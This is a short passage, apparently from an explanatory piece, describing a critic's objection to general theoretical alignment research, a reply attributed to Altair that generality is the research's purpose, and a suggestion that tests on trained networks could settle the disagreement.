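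A critic of this approach replied that experiments are needed to find out whether a consistent set of symbols describes anything real. The critic also noted that the field's main research programmes would look the same whatever kind of AI companies built, and concluded that the programmes would be useless in practice. Altair would see that generality as the purpose of the research. Tests on trained networks could help settle the disagreement, because a theory that applies to every agent should apply to the ones people can already examine.
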